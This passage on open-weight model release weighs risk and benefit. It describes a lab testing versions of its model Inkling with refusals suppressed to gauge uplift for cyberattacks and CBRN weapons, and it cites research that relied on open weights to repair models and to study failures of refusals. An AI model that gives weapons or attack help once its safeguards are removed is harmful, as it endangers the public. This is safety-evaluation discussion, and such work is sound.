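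Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer has to consider what it could do without its refusals. Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate how much they could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that Inkling posed no risk of giving material help beyond what other open-weight models already offered. That standard depends on the models already available, so it becomes easier to meet as others release more capable ones.

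Open weights also help defenders. Schlarmann and colleagues could repair CLIP only because Radford and colleagues had released it, and Zhang and colleagues needed access to internal vectors to find out why refusals failed on images. Anyone with enough computing power could run the missing tests on Gemma 4 12B without Google DeepMind's permission.
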